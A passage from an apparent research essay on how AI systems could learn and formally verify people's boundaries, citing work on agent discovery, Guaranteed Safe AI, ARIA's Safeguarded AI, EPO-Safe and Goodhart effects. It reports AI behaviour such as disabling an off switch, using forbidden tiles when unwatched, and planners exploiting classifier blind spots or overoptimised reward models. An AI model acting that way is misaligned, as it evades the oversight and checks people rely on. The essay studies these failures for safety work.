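A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The guarantee holds because Bob's latent must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Alice's latent, which she can determine from either one. The converse holds because Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since once X₁ is known, it has no uncertainty left that X₂ could share. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

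Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk of moderate size is enough to determine the temperature, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent once the temperature is known. Two physicists may therefore have very different theories of the gas, but if both theories fully explain how the chunks are related, both must include temperature somewhere.

The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol considers every bias of a coin equally likely, flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, she has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, because the two majorities tend to differ only when the coin is nearly fair. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows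 the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side.

A person is a harder case than a gas. Suppose one camera photographs a woman in the morning and another photographs her that evening. Each photograph shows exactly who she is. Her mood that day is equally likely to be good or bad, and each photograph shows it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the latent contains only her identity, the photographs share 0.32 bits of information about her mood that the latent does not explain, so mediation fails. If the latent also contains her mood, mediation holds, but each photograph leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent, so redundancy fails. People have many such partly visible properties, including health, plans and loyalties. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent does not always exist.

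Boundaries make this problem worse, because redundancy requires that an observer can read the latent in more than one place, and a boundary limits what an outside observer can read of the interior. The body is therefore a better candidate for a natural latent than the mind, since it leaves traces all around it. If consent is an inner attitude, it is a poor candidate, because a patient may show it only to her surgeon.

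The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observables. If an AI system predicts a person's behaviour much better than her neighbours can, this assumption fails for that behaviour, though it may hold for something simpler, such as where her body is. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The agents would also have to decide which natural latents deserve protection, since temperature is as natural a latent as any.

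### Finding agents by experiment

Researchers could test a system for agency directly instead of relying on whatever concepts a learner forms. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

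0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. The two figures swap, and the mouse starts to go left. It would also change its choice if the ice made it slip three times out of four. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. So the mouse is an agent and the rock is not, although both may produce the best possible result for some goal.

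Kenton and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this systematically. It changes how one variable depends on its causes, holds the others fixed, and records which other dependencies change in response. It also separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about position only as a way to reach the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every intervention.

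Experiments can reveal an influence that infiltration misses, such as that of the coin that always lands heads. An experimenter who turned the coin to tails would immediately see the agent's interior change.

But the experimenter must already have the right variables. If the model leaves out the mouse's choice and includes its position, the algorithm labels the position as the decision. In their forum summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and goals make sense only relative to a choice of variables, which they call a frame. The result also depends on the model's level of detail. In one common design for a learning system, an "actor" picks actions using the reward predictions of a "critic". A detailed model of this design contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider both accurate. For a person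 in a crowd, somebody would have to supply variables such as "where she is" and "what she does", so the problem of moving agents must be solved before the experiment starts.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as adapting. A thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They would count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, they say a network with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but the network together with its training process is. Yet a fixed network that walks towards any cheese it sees will go left when the cheese moves left, which can be described as a new policy or as the old policy with a new input. A commenter on the summary argues that the formalism offers no way to tell policy variables from input variables. If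 he is right, whether a system counts as an agent depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. A patient under anaesthetic adapts to nothing, so she counts as an agent only if the analyst includes her waking hours.

The algorithm also fails when agents have the same goal. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it must infer from her behaviour. Because the robot and the human share a goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers call this answer incorrect and hope to fix it. A boundary specification with the same mistake would treat a surgical robot whose only goal is its patient's good as part of the same agent as the patient, so the robot's incision would not cross a boundary.

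### Finding agents in a recording

Experiments on people are expensive, and many would be unethical, so an algorithm that could find agents from observations alone would be useful. Unsupervised agent discovery, a method whose developer described it in December 2025 and released code for it, is an attempt to do this. Its input is a table of measurements over time, with no labels showing which measurements belong to which agent.

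The program first discards variables that show too little activity. It then calculates the mutual information between the remaining variables and groups those that share a lot of it into N clusters, each of which is a candidate agent. Next, it tests whether each cluster forms a Markov blanket with its interior. Given the cluster's present variables, its next interior state should be independent of the next state of everything outside. To allow for leaks, the test accepts up to ε bits of remaining mutual information. If the clusters fail, the program reduces N and clusters again. Once they pass, it sorts the variables in each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones, which correspond to Critch's P, A and V, and treats the rest as external.

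The developer ran this on simulated agents, simple controllers that share an environment, and reports several failures. Agents quickly merge into one when they share resources or otherwise interact. The retry step helps explain this, because a lower N can only make the clusters larger. If the program gets down to a single cluster, no active variable is left outside it to fail the test. A looser ε would stop the merging earlier, but it would also let through clusters that leak. If the program groups a mother and her son as one agent, her hitting him is an event inside that agent and does not violate its boundary.

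Agents that behave identically also count as one, even if they are far apart. Solar panels that all respond to sunlight in the same way form a single cluster, which the test confirms as a single agent. The developer found this counterintuitive at first but came to accept it. Counting such agents as one is a reasonable description of the information in the recording, but not a reasonable guide to protection, because two people who do the same work on the same shift are still two people.

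The program also needs many samples, so it will probably misclassify variables that rarely change. The developer redesigned the simulated agents to avoid rare changes, but real agents have many of them. An implanted defibrillator may fire once in five years, so a month of observing a patient would give the program no statistical basis for placing the device inside her boundary.

Finally, a common cause that is missing from the recording can mislead the program. If two neighbours wake whenever a siren sounds, and nobody recorded the siren, the neighbours will seem to influence each other. The method needs measurements of an agent's interior, and nobody can measure a human being's interior in full, so much of what matters will be missing from any recording of people. The developer says that the method does not yet discover agents in real-world data, but argues that a specialised algorithm should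 be able to, because humans have learned to identify agents in complex data. This is a good reason to think some algorithm exists. But humans do it partly by prodding things and partly by being agents themselves, and a program that searches a fixed table has neither advantage.

None of this settles the scale at which to look. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, proposes to choose the scale by effective information. This is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when every present state is equally likely. Grouping states can increase it. Take a system with four states. From any of the first three it moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it never moves. Its effective information is

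2 − ¾ · log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits

If we treat the first three states as one, the system has two states and never switches between them, so the effective information rises to one bit. At the scale where effective information is highest, the draft proposes learning a graph of which parts send information to which, and placing agent boundaries where little information flows.

The draft argues that natural selection makes the two steps agree, since systems that persist tend to control their own future and to have clean boundaries. It reports no experiments. Even if the argument is sound, a single best scale is not quite what a specification needs. A hospital can be described at the scale of cells, patients, wards or the whole hospital, and the patients need protection whether or not effective information peaks at their scale.

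### Learning violations from people's judgements

Even if a system knows where everyone's boundary lies, it still has to learn which crossings people regard as violations. Researchers can find this out by asking people. Nobody seems to have trained a model on judgements about agent boundaries in Critch's sense, so the nearest evidence is by analogy, from studies of privacy and law.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built an assistant that predicts which personal data a user would let an AI agent share. An agent that books a flight may need its user's name and date of birth, but a malicious booking tool might also request a passport number, which a domestic flight does not require. Sharing data moves it out of the user's private sphere, with or without her permission, so deciding whether to share it resembles judging a boundary crossing.

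The researchers recruited 205 participants through Prolific, a service that supplies people for online studies. On a website, the participants trained an imaginary personal assistant by deciding what it could share in scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other matters. The researchers warned them that the tools might be malicious or request more data than they needed. The prediction model combines a language model, which uses the user's own earlier decisions, with collaborative filtering, which uses the decisions of similar users.

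The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any record of the user's own decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a record of one to four queries improved this by 10.8%. Much of what the model has to learn is therefore about the individual, which fits the earlier point that people differ in what they welcome from a friend. When the researchers counted only the model's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but at least a quarter of the requests then had no prediction.

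The errors matter more than the accuracy for a specification that has to prevent violations. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If "share" is the positive answer, users agreed with 92.8% of the permissions the model granted, and the model granted 85.2% of the permissions users wanted. If the accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of predictions, users would have allowed about 696 of every 1,000 requests and refused about 304. The model would wrongly block about 103 of the 696 and wrongly allow about 46 of the 304, or roughly 15% of the requests that users would refuse.

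By the same calculation, if the mix of requests was the same, an assistant that said yes to everything would be right about 70% of the time, slightly more often than the model without a user's history. A model's overall accuracy can look respectable even if it learns little about refusals, the cases a boundary exists for.

The judgements are also imperfect. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access for the task. A learner that copies these decisions exactly will copy the mistakes. Identifying a permission as too generous requires a standard other than the decision itself, such as what the task needed, and somebody has to state that standard or find other data for it.

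A specification for a powerful system would have to cover far more than data sharing, and collecting people's judgements on everything would be slow. Language models may already have picked up many of these judgements from human writing. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested this by giving models the scenarios from three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models made nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, each in a fresh session so that a model could not adjust its answers to match one another. Arbel then compared how judgements shifted when he changed one detail of a scenario.

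The result on consent is the most relevant. People tend to think that a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about some other fact, even when the other fact matters more to the person deceived. A patient might care more about how long she will be off work than about which of two similar operations she has, but most people would say that a lie about the operation undermines her consent more. Arbel found the same pattern in the models. A drafter working from first principles would probably miss this exception, because the obvious rule is that a lie undermines consent in proportion to how much it matters to the person deceived.

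The study of negligence found that models agree with people only in part. Human participants had rated, on a 21-point scale, how negligent someone was for failing to take a precaution. They rated the failure 4.98 points higher when 90% of people took the precaution than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap made a difference of only 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Arbel repeated the experiment with seven models, mostly leading ones of 2025, in two conditions. In one, the model played a person with a given age, background and politics in each session, and in the other it had no persona. Across the models, custom changed the ratings by 9.71 points and cost by 4.41. All but one of the models gave more weight to custom than to cost, as people do, but the effect of custom was nearly twice as large as in people and the effect of cost about four times as large.

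Arbel wants to give courts a rough check on their intuitions. For that purpose the direction of an effect matters most, and he advises caution about its size. A boundary specification needs the size as well, because at some point it must turn a score into a yes or a no. If a rule treats any score above a fixed cutoff as a violation, a model that ranks all the considerations correctly but exaggerates some of them will put many cases on the wrong side of the cutoff, particularly those where the considerations conflict.

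Anyone who wants to train a specification on people's judgements should also worry about how much weight those people give to custom. If people excuse carelessness because it is common, a learner will pick up a standard that falls as behaviour gets worse. davidad ran into the same difficulty with advertising. Training on human judgements settles which customs deserve respect by adopting whatever customs the respondents happened to have.

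The natural abstraction argument helps less here than it did with bodies. Two learners that predict the same world may arrive at the same concept of a body, because bodies account for so much of what they observe. Their observations don't push them in the same way to agree about whether a wife may read her husband's letters. Societies have answered that question differently, and a learner can predict all their answers without adopting any of them. Engineers would have to choose whose judgements to use and how to combine them, and this choice is as normative as any clause a drafter writes.

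Labels are also limited in what they can convey. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a training objective cannot depend directly on variables that developers cannot observe. Its example is a drone that sends its camera and laser measurements to a human operator. The operator and the drone's AI system receive the same data, but the AI system may have a much better idea of what objects are out there. The developers can reward answers for matching the data they see, but not directly for matching the objects.

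Labels for violations have the same weakness. Suppose people label 1,000 recorded scenes in which every violation is visible. The rules "this is a violation" and "this would look like a violation to the person labelling it" then fit all 1,000 labels equally well. They give different answers in a case like the secretly edited calendar, where the woman sees nothing wrong. More labels of the same kind would not help. The developers would need scenes in which somebody later uncovered the hidden influence and corrected the label, and they can collect such scenes only for influences that people eventually uncover.

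So far, learned models agree fairly well with people about everyday permissions and about which considerations matter in ordinary disputes. Wu and colleagues and Arbel measured this on scenarios that researchers wrote to resemble daily life. The 15% error rate on refusals is an average over the requests in one such collection. The model could be wrong much more often on requests chosen because it gets them wrong, and neither study tried to find such requests.

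## The case for learning the boundary and checking it formally

Engineers could search for such requests before anyone relies on the model, and surround it with written rules that limit the damage from its mistakes. Both measures combine learning with explicit structure. A learning algorithm supplies concepts that are too complex to define by hand, such as "person" and "consent". People then specify how these concepts relate and what must never happen, and a program checks plans against that specification.

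*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a general framework for this. The framework has the same three components as the earlier plan by davidad, the paper's first author: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier also produces a certificate that others can check.

Suppose a robot helps a frail man out of bed. The world model predicts how the arm, the mattress and the man will move under each possible command. The specification forbids some outcomes, such as a broken wrist. The verifier proves that the robot's controller avoids these outcomes in the model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it causes one. Without a world model, the verifier could check only how the robot's commands depend on its inputs, for example that a speck of dust on the camera does not change them. It could not check whether a command would break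 the man's wrist, because that depends on what happens after the command is given.

Each component can be weaker or stronger. A world model might be a black-box simulator, a causal model fully audited by experts, or a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee requires at least a known limit on how much of the state space remains unchecked.

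They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They would instead assume a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the plan to be safe under all of them. The robot must then avoid hurting the man whether he leans forward, sits still or grabs the rail. Somebody has to choose the set carefully, because if it includes the man throwing himself at the arm at any moment, no plan that moves the arm will pass.

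### From human intuition to a complete definition

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a specification on a scale of how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The last column of the table below applies each level to the robot and the man's body.

| Level | Source of the specification | Applied to the man's body |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | Nothing restricts what the robot does to him |
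| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions and preferences | Judges watch the robot lift people and decide whether it looks safe |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Do not touch him against his will" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The grip never exceeds a fixed force |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top level, with neural networks for some concepts | Nothing may enter what one network classifies as his body unless another detects consent |
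| 5 | Formal parts that AI composes and people audit | AI builds "body" and "consent" out of smaller definitions, and people check them all |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | People define "body", "entry" and "consent" in full |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want | His boundary counts as far as people want it to |

Hand-written boundaries are at levels 3 and 6, with the mixed specification between them at level 4. A rule about grip force can be exact and still fail to cover the sedative in his tea. Critch's definition would belong at level 6 if someone supplied its missing details. Narrow rules can still protect bodies without defining them. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one early application, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

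A language model that interprets a written instruction is at level 2, and neural networks inside a formal rule are at level 4. A model trained only on people's choices has no level. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss it under reward learning, which assumes that a reward function can capture what people want and tries to infer it from data. Several functions usually fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. For example, a man who never opens his wife's letters may respect her privacy, or he may not be curious. The results also depend heavily on what the algorithm assumes about how people choose, and people usually can't read the finished model. Many of these problems also affect designs in which a robot learns a person's goals by cooperating with that person.

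### Written logic with learned words

At level 4, a formal specification uses neural networks as predicates. A person writes the sentence, and the networks supply the meaning of the words that nobody can define. For the man's bodily boundary, and everyone else's, the sentence might be:

*For everything that the network PERSON recognises in the modelled world, the probability that the robot causes an object or substance to enter that person's body, at a moment when the network CONSENT gives a negative answer, is at most one in a million per day.*

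A third network might decide what counts as the inside of a body. A drafter would write "for everything", "causes", "at a moment when" and the number by hand, and could define "causes" by comparing the plan with doing nothing. ARIA's May 2026 thesis gives an example of a specification that limits harm relative to doing nothing.

Reviewers can argue about the written parts without understanding the networks. They might notice, for instance, that the limit applies to each person separately. In a city of five million people, a fleet of robots that reached the limit for everyone would cause five violations a day on average, which they may consider far too many.

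Separate predicates also let engineers choose which mistakes to risk. If PERSON misses someone, that person loses all protection, whereas if it mistakes a coat for a person, the robot only has to steer around the coat. With CONSENT, the dangerous mistake is detecting consent that wasn't given. If both networks give scores between 0 and 1, engineers could protect anything above 0.05 on PERSON and accept consent only above 0.99. A single network trained to detect violations has only one cutoff, so engineers could not count more things as people without also becoming stricter about consent. The verifier still assumes the networks' answers are correct, so its proof does not cover their errors.

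Some specifications do not need a learned predicate for "person". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can formalise the safety of a self-driving car as a whole even when they cannot formalise what it means for its object detector to be correct. In a simulated street, pedestrians are objects that the designer placed in the scene, so "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is well defined without reference to camera images. The specification does not depend on the learned detector, which is checked as part of the car. This works only if the world model contains the people who need protection.

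### Approving the model's vocabulary

davidad would have people check this. His main intention in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* is for them to help create the world model's ontology, the list of the kinds of things it contains and the ways they can be related. The boundaries could then be a layer of interpretation on top.

In ARIA's original thesis for Safeguarded AI, davidad argued in 2024 that the world is too complex for anyone to write out its ontology by hand. People would instead agree on a general modelling language, of which differential equations are a simple example. AI assistants near human level would help write models in that language under expert supervision. Every proof would depend on these models, so teams of people would have to audit them.

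In a hospital, the assistants might draft a model with patients, nurses, beds and drug pumps. Once the experts approve it, another program could look for parts whose insides are mostly separate from their surroundings, and people would mark the ones that deserve protection. If they later change their minds about whether the pumps deserve protection, they can revise the markings without rebuilding the model.

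But experts who care mainly about prediction might approve a model that contains beds and occupancy rates but no patients. In that model, sending a man home against his will appears only as a bed becoming free, and no layer of interpretation can recover the missing patient. This may be why davidad also considers building the concept of a boundary into the modelling language. He thinks this would make beings with moral claims more likely to appear in the ontology. It might also help with modelling at several scales, for example when engineers represent a fluid as cells with a net flow across their boundaries. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* reports that he wants the ban on crossing boundaries to apply at several levels of the world model. A patient who is missing from the ward-level model could then still be protected in a more detailed one.

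### Searching for counterexamples

A learner can also propose a rule while a second program, a falsifier, searches for cases that break it. Each counterexample goes back into the learner's data. Suppose the robot's arm can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs this distance in metres to stop:

v² / 4

The learner's data covers only speeds up to 1 metre per second. It proposes that the arm can always stop before touching the man if its distance from him, in metres, is at least a quarter of its speed. The falsifier finds that at 2 metres per second the rule allows a distance of 0.5 metres, but the arm needs 1 metre to stop. The learner changes the rule to half the speed, and the falsifier finds a counterexample at 3 metres per second, where the rule allows 1.5 metres and the arm needs 2.25. Eventually the learner may propose the correct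 formula, v²/4. A solver can then prove that no counterexample exists at any speed, including untested speeds.

ARIA plans a similar process for neural certificates in its 2026 thesis. A neural certificate is a learned function whose existence implies that a system has some property. It is much easier to check than to find. For example, it might assign every state a number that always falls as the system runs, which would show that the system settles down. When a certificate fails, ARIA's tools would store the counterexamples and use them in the next search.

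In the braking example, an equation determines what counts as a failure. No equation does this for consent, so a person has to recognise the counterexamples. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Suppose one candidate forbids objects and substances from entering a body, and another protects the working of everything inside it. Both forbid a stabbing and permit a handshake, but only the second forbids using a radio signal to reprogram a sleeping man's pacemaker. People can easily judge this case once they see it, even if neither drafter had thought of it. But comparing the candidates won't reveal a mistake they share, such as relying on a network that misses patients under surgical drapes.

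### Learning readable rules from one bit at a time

Most people would find a rule in ordinary language easier to audit than one in formal logic. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests whether a language model can learn ordinary-language rules from very little feedback. The study is evidence about agent boundaries only by analogy, because most of its hazards are things like boxes, buttons and forbidden tiles.

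In Gallego's method, EPO-Safe, a language model plans a series of moves in a small grid. It can see a reward, but Gallego judges the model by a hidden score that also counts safety. The only safety information the model gets is one bit per move, indicating whether the move was dangerous. After three attempts, it reflects on them and rewrites a set of rules in English. Its weights do not change and it starts each attempt without any memory, so everything it has learned must be in those rules.

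Gallego ran three rounds of three attempts, repeated the experiment with three random seeds, and used two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. He compared EPO-Safe with three alternatives. In one, the model reflected in the same way but saw only the reward. The others did not include reflection. One used a fixed instruction to reach the goal efficiently, and the other a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The median hidden scores in the last round with Claude were:

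| Gridworld | What the model should avoid | EPO-Safe | Reward only | Fixed instruction | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner for good | 43 | 35 | 38 | 35 |
| Off Switch | Disabling its own interruption | 42 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent Supervisor | Using a forbidden tile when nobody is watching | 25 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat Race | Going the wrong way round to collect reward | 20 | −10 | 20 | 20 |
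| Whisky & Gold | Taking an item that randomises its later moves | 44 | 44 | −4 | −4 |

In Side Effects, EPO-Safe produced the rule "X cells are directionally hazardous: entering from the north is dangerous", which correctly identifies the hazard. The model that reflected only on reward wrote a rule never to move away from the goal, which ruled out the safe detour. In Boat Race, the model was safe without reflection, and reflecting on reward made it much less safe. Readable rules are therefore not enough for safety, since a model can write clear rules for doing the wrong thing.

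The result for Absent Supervisor is less certain. Gallego writes that EPO-Safe scored 41 with both models, but his results for Claude give a median of 25, with runs between 17 and 41. With Gemini the median was 41, but so was the median from reflecting on reward alone. He also tried five text scenarios with similar hazards, such as a database migration, where EPO-Safe drew no warnings from either model by the second round. Giving the model a single bit for each whole attempt gave the same final results in the gridworlds, though sometimes a round later.

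Gallego argues that learning rules is useful even when a monitor already knows which moves are dangerous, because recognising a danger is easier than explaining it. A reviewer can see that pushing a box caused harm without working out that the direction of the push mattered. This is plausibly true of boundaries too, so reviewers could flag a care robot's worst moments and let the model propose the rules.

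Human reviewers would sometimes flag harmless moves, so Gallego added false alarms. When half of all harmless moves set off an alarm, the hidden score fell by 15% on average. Absent Supervisor was the most sensitive to false alarms, and its score dropped to 17 once a fifth of harmless moves set them off. Gallego compares this with a score of 41 without false alarms, but the drop would be much smaller if measured from the median of 25. The simulated monitor also never missed a danger, which matters more for boundaries because human reviewers would miss hidden influences like the secretly edited calendar.

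A rule of this kind is at level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, because a black-box model still interprets it. People can read the rule about X cells, but they have no proof that the model will follow it in a new grid. An engineer could translate the rule into logic and check each plan against it. Translating "X cell" and "north" would be easy, but a rule about consent would again need a learned predicate.

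### What happened to Safeguarded AI

davidad designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million in funding, to demonstrate a version of the whole combination. The 2024 thesis describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would learn the real-world consequences of another system's actions and keep it within agreed limits. One part of the programme would develop the modelling tools, another the machine learning, and a third would apply the results to fields such as electricity grids and clinical trials. By April 2025, nine teams had funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

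That November, ARIA dropped the machine-learning part. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that leading models had improved faster than he expected. He thought that many of the capabilities a dedicated team would have developed would soon arrive anyway, and that the selection would probably have ended without a winner. ARIA moved the £18 million to the modelling and proof tools. It later turned the applications part towards cybersecurity and cancelled a planned second call for projects that control physical systems, though the existing projects continue to their scheduled end. In the 2026 thesis, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers seems less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

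The results ARIA has described so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. In September 2026, ARIA opened another call, in which teams will work in eight-week cycles while a central partner attacks the systems they have verified. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

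The 2026 thesis does not mention agent boundaries, and neither do the titles of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists. In late 2025, davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A firewall is one of Critch's everyday examples of a boundary, but it is not a boundary around a person.

Some of the remaining research would still help anyone specify a person's boundary. As AI takes over the search for proofs, ARIA expects trust to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so it funds tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions in specifications. It also funds research on how those affected could agree on acceptable risks, such as the one-in-a-million limit above. ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, and it does not report that learned predicates failed. But without the second call for physical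 applications, the programme is less likely to test learned predicates where people could get hurt.

### Whether verification can scale

A world model detailed enough to include people may be too large for any verifier. A commenter pointed out to davidad that tools listing the states one at a time will run out of compute and miss some, and that if engineers group the states instead, the result depends on the quality of the grouping.

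The size of the problem grows quickly. If a model has 20 variables and engineers divide each into ten ranges, they get 10²⁰ cells. Halving the width of each range to get a tighter bound multiplies that number by 2²⁰, or about a million.

davidad replies that a loose bound is not dangerous as long as it is sound. If the limit on the risk is too high to justify confidence, nobody releases the plan. Suppose the operators accept a risk of 1%, the plan's risk in the model is 0.2%, and the verifier can prove only that it is below 7%. The operators lose a useful plan, but nobody gets hurt.

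He doesn't expect existing methods to scale well either. He would use AI to search for proofs that combine many kinds of argument, and he thinks the hard part is a modelling language that lets engineers build large models out of smaller ones. If the 20 variables formed four groups of five that could be checked separately, there would be only 400,000 cells (4 × 10⁵), plus the work of checking how the groups interact. Boundaries might help here, since by definition they are places where influence passes through few channels.

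Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They would include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model should be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

An error rate of one in a thousand per step gives a guarantee of only 37% over 1,000 steps, while one in a million gives 99.9%. They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This doesn't show that people could audit such a model.

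Withholding a plan is also safe only if nobody uses an unverified system instead. If a hospital's verified robot never gets permission to lift anyone, for example, the hospital may buy an unverified one. davidad thought his architecture would most likely fail by producing AI systems that do nothing, and he gave it only about a 30% chance of working in time. The 2024 thesis expressed the hope that countries would cooperate if verified systems could make the world safe within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

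## What happens when a strong optimiser works against the boundary

A planner searches through many candidate plans and keeps the highest-scoring one that the specification permits, whether that specification is handwritten, learned or both. Accuracy figures for learned models, such as the 85% that Wu and colleagues measured for data-sharing decisions, describe cases that nobody selected for their score.

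Suppose one plan in 100 violates someone's boundary, and a learned classifier misses one violation in 100. A plan drawn at random is then a missed violation only once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that violating plans score higher than all the others, perhaps because a robot that ignores consent gets patients out of bed faster. The planner generates N plans, discards those the classifier rejects and keeps the best of the rest. It ends up with a violation whenever the classifier has missed at least one, which has probability

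1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

This is 1% for 100 plans, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000, although the classifier is equally accurate in each case.

A better classifier postpones the problem. To keep the probability at 1% in a search of a million plans, the classifier could miss at most one violation in a million. To be 95% confident of that rate, engineers would have to test the classifier on about 3 million labelled violations and find no misses. A search of ten million plans would require ten times as many test violations.

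The example assumes that violations score higher. If scores were unrelated to violations, the best permitted plan would be a missed violation once in 10,000 times, however many plans were searched. In an intermediate case, where scores follow a bell curve and violating plans score two standard deviations higher on average, the chance that the best permitted plan is a missed violation is about 4% for 10,000 plans, 10% for 100,000 and 43% for ten million. Violating plans are likely to have some advantage, since a boundary that ruled out only low-scoring plans would be unnecessary.

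A low average error does not by itself limit the harm, because the errors might fall on exactly the plans that score highest. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a related model in which an agent pursues an imperfect objective over a large space of outcomes. They find that the outcome is catastrophic with high probability.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

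*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and the measure that stands for it. In the paper's basic model, a regulator who cannot observe the goal permits every state whose measure reaches a threshold. A boundary classifier with a cutoff works the same way.

A regressional Goodhart effect occurs because selecting for a high measurement also selects for errors that raise the measurement. Suppose a model rates how gently each plan handles a frail man, and its errors vary as much as the true gentleness does. If both follow bell curves, plans rated 4 points above average are, on average, only 2 points above average in true gentleness. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest to beat, because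 Bayesian reasoning can discount high ratings. These views are compatible, because discounting every rating by half corrects the forecast but leaves the same plan at the top.

In an extremal Goodhart effect, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Ordinary patients who stay calm during a lift are less likely to be resisting it, so a classifier might learn to treat calm as a sign of consent. A search for the calmest possible patient will find one under heavy sedation. The classifier's training data may have contained too few cases to show the true relationship, or the relationship may be different for sedated patients. *Embedded Agency* describes this effect as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

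Causal Goodhart effects arise when someone acts on a measure in a way that changes its relation to what it was meant to measure. Signed forms are good evidence of consent as long as patients sign because they agree. If a system gets more signatures by adding a consent clause to the lunch menu, the signatures are no longer good evidence of consent.

An adversarial Goodhart effect requires another agent with its own goals. If a hospital's system accepts consent from a registered guardian, a company that wants to test its device on patients can pay relatives to register. This makes the rule useless even if the system follows it perfectly.

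These effects can occur together. A planner optimising for both a signature and a calm patient may sedate the patient and then put a pen in his hand. A planner can go wrong in the first three ways without an adversary or any intention to deceive.

### How much optimisation a learned measure can take

Nobody seems to have measured what happens when a planner optimises against a classifier for agent boundaries. The closest evidence is by analogy with reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train language models, so researchers have studied what happens when that training goes too far.

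Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and measured how the gold model scored the results. They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, in which the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

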